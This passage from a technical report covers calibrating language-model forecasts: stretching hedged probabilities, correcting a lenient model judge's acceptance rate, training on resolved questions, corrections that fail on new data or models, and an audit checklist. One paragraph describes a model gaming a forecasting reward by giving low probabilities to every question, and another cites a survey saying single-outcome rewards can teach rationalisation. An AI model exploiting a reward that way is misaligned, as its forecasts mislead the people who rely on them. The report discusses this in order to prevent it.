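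On 498 questions, the stretch improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, so the forecasts were probably too close to 50%. But the language model may not have caused all of the hedging. The superforecasters' median forecasts on the same benchmark also scored best after a stretch of 1.72, perhaps because combining several people's forecasts pulls them toward the middle. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports slightly worse results from applying the same √3 to different forecasts.

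Metaculus later recalibrated its bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. The Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The yes/no gain could come from removing a 13-point tilt or from reducing hedging, and Metaculus's summary doesn't give the fitted intercept and slope needed to tell which. The multiple-choice gain must come from correcting hedging, overconfidence or a preference for particular options, because the options' probabilities must add up to 100%, which rules out a general tilt toward "yes".

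### Adjusting a model judge

A company that uses a model to check work can correct for leniency with a sample of work that people have marked. It needs two rates: the share of good work that the judge accepts, s, and the share of bad work that it accepts, f. If the judge accepts a share A of a new batch, the share that is really good is about

(A − f) / (s − f)

Many judges in Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback accepted roughly 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones. If a judge with exactly those rates accepts 93.2% of a new batch, the formula gives (93.2 − 75) / (96 − 75), or about 87% valid.

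If only 8% of the work is bad, people have to mark about 600 random pieces to find 50 failures. Before counting other sources of error, the standard error of the corrected figure in this example is about 4 points with 50 failures and about 2 with 200. Looking for failures deliberately takes less marking, and is legitimate as long as they resemble the ones the judge will be given. Because the judge's two acceptance rates are so close, the formula also multiplies any error in A by nearly five.

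The formula corrects the total, not the individual verdicts. The company will know roughly how many bad pieces got through, but not which ones.

### Training on what happened

Developers can also train a model on forecasting questions with known outcomes, using the Brier score as the reward. In theory this removes both a lean and hedging, because the model gets the best long-run reward by forecasting the true probability. But each question gives only a weak signal. If an event has a 35% chance of happening, a forecast of 35% scores 0.08 better than a forecast of 45% when the event doesn't happen, and 0.12 worse when it does. On average the 35% forecast scores only 0.01 better, and it scores worse on 35% of such questions. It takes about 360 questions for that average advantage to reach two standard errors.

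*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) makes a similar criticism of yes/no questions, which often reward bad reasoning because it has a good chance of being right by luck. It instead trains a model to name an outcome and give its probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome.

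Large training sets overcome much of the noise. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on prediction-market questions and news headlines in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, and much better calibrated. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), the training used more than 110,000 resolved events, with the relevant information already collected for the model.

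In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5 on about 2,100 Polymarket questions and had it do its own searching during training. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and the model learned to search less, from 3.8 attempts per forecast to 2.25. It did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 on a variant of the Brier score (0.254 against 0.256), but a difference that small on 265 questions could easily be luck.

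Those headline results don't measure direction, so they don't show whether the training removed a lean toward "yes". The closest thing to a directional result is still the later study of GPT-OSS-120B, in which training probably reduced an upward lean.

Training could also replace one lean with another. Most market questions resolve "no", so a model can earn rewards by learning to give low probabilities to every question. It would then underestimate both "Will the firm fail?" and "Will the firm survive?". Developers could prevent this by asking every training question in both directions, so that half of the answers are "yes" and a general preference for low probabilities no longer raises the model's reward.

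### When a correction stops working

Suppose a company tests two models on a list of questions where 35% of the events happen. Both models' forecasts average 42.5%, so the company subtracts 7.5 points from every forecast. One model has a yes bias of 7.5 points. The other moves every forecast halfway to 50%. The company then uses both on new questions, where 60% of the events happen.

| Model | First list, corrected average | New list, original average | New list, corrected average |
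|---|---|---|---|
| Yes bias | 35% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Hedging | 35% | 55% | 47.5% |

The correction works again for the first model. On the new list, it moves the hedging model from 5 points too low to 12.5 points too low, which raises the tilt's contribution to the Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.0156. The two models' averages on the first list were identical, so they didn't reveal the difference between the models. Comparing low and high forecasts would have revealed it, if the list had enough high ones.

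The tests in *AIA Forecaster* show a loss of this kind. A correction can also take forms other than an intercept and slope. Isotonic regression, for example, lets it follow any rising curve. The table gives the improvement in the Brier score when the researchers fitted each correction to questions from the same benchmark (leaving out the question being corrected) and to questions from a different benchmark.

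| Correction | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.0069 | 0.0036 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0043 | 0.0006 |

Platt scaling lost about half of its benefit on unfamiliar questions, and isotonic regression lost most of it. The fixed √3 correction, which the team took from earlier research rather than fitting it to the data, gained 0.0064. A flexible correction can more easily fit the peculiarities of one list of questions.

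A correction that suits one model may also be wrong for the next. By Cho and Koshiyama's scores, subtracting 3 points from every answer would cancel Claude Haiku 4.5's acquiescence. Opus 4.6 already underestimates by about 2.5 points, so the same subtraction would make it underestimate by about 5.5. Stretching forecasts toward 0% or 100% makes them worse if the new model is overconfident. One bot maker told Metaculus that switching to Opus 4.6 halfway through the spring 2026 tournament had hurt the bot because of the new model's overconfidence.

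Several other bot makers had tried stretching and given it up. Among 41 bots in Metaculus's spring survey, those that stretched their forecasts tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30), though this wasn't statistically significant and the bots differed in many other ways. Capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum was associated with better scores among the fall winners, but not in the spring. Both results are reasons to retest remedies each season, though neither proves that a remedy stopped working.

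### Auditing a model before use

A bank or a company could check a model as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred resolved questions like the ones the model will face, all decided after its training text ends. Record what share resolved "yes", and label the good and bad outcomes before looking at any forecasts.
2. Ask every question both ways, in separate conversations and without a user's opinion. Add the two answers, subtract 100 and halve the result to get the acquiescence. This needs no outcomes.
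3. Repeat some of the questions with a hopeful user and a sceptical one, and then with the same opinions from a third person.
4. Combine the two-way answers and compare them with the outcomes, separately for good and bad events and for low and high forecasts. Fit an intercept and slope to the older questions, and keep the correction only if it improves the forecasts on the newer ones.
5. Save the model version, the prompt and the share of "yes" outcomes with the correction. Repeat the two-way test whenever the model or prompt changes, and refit the correction if the test gives a different answer or the share of "yes" outcomes moves.
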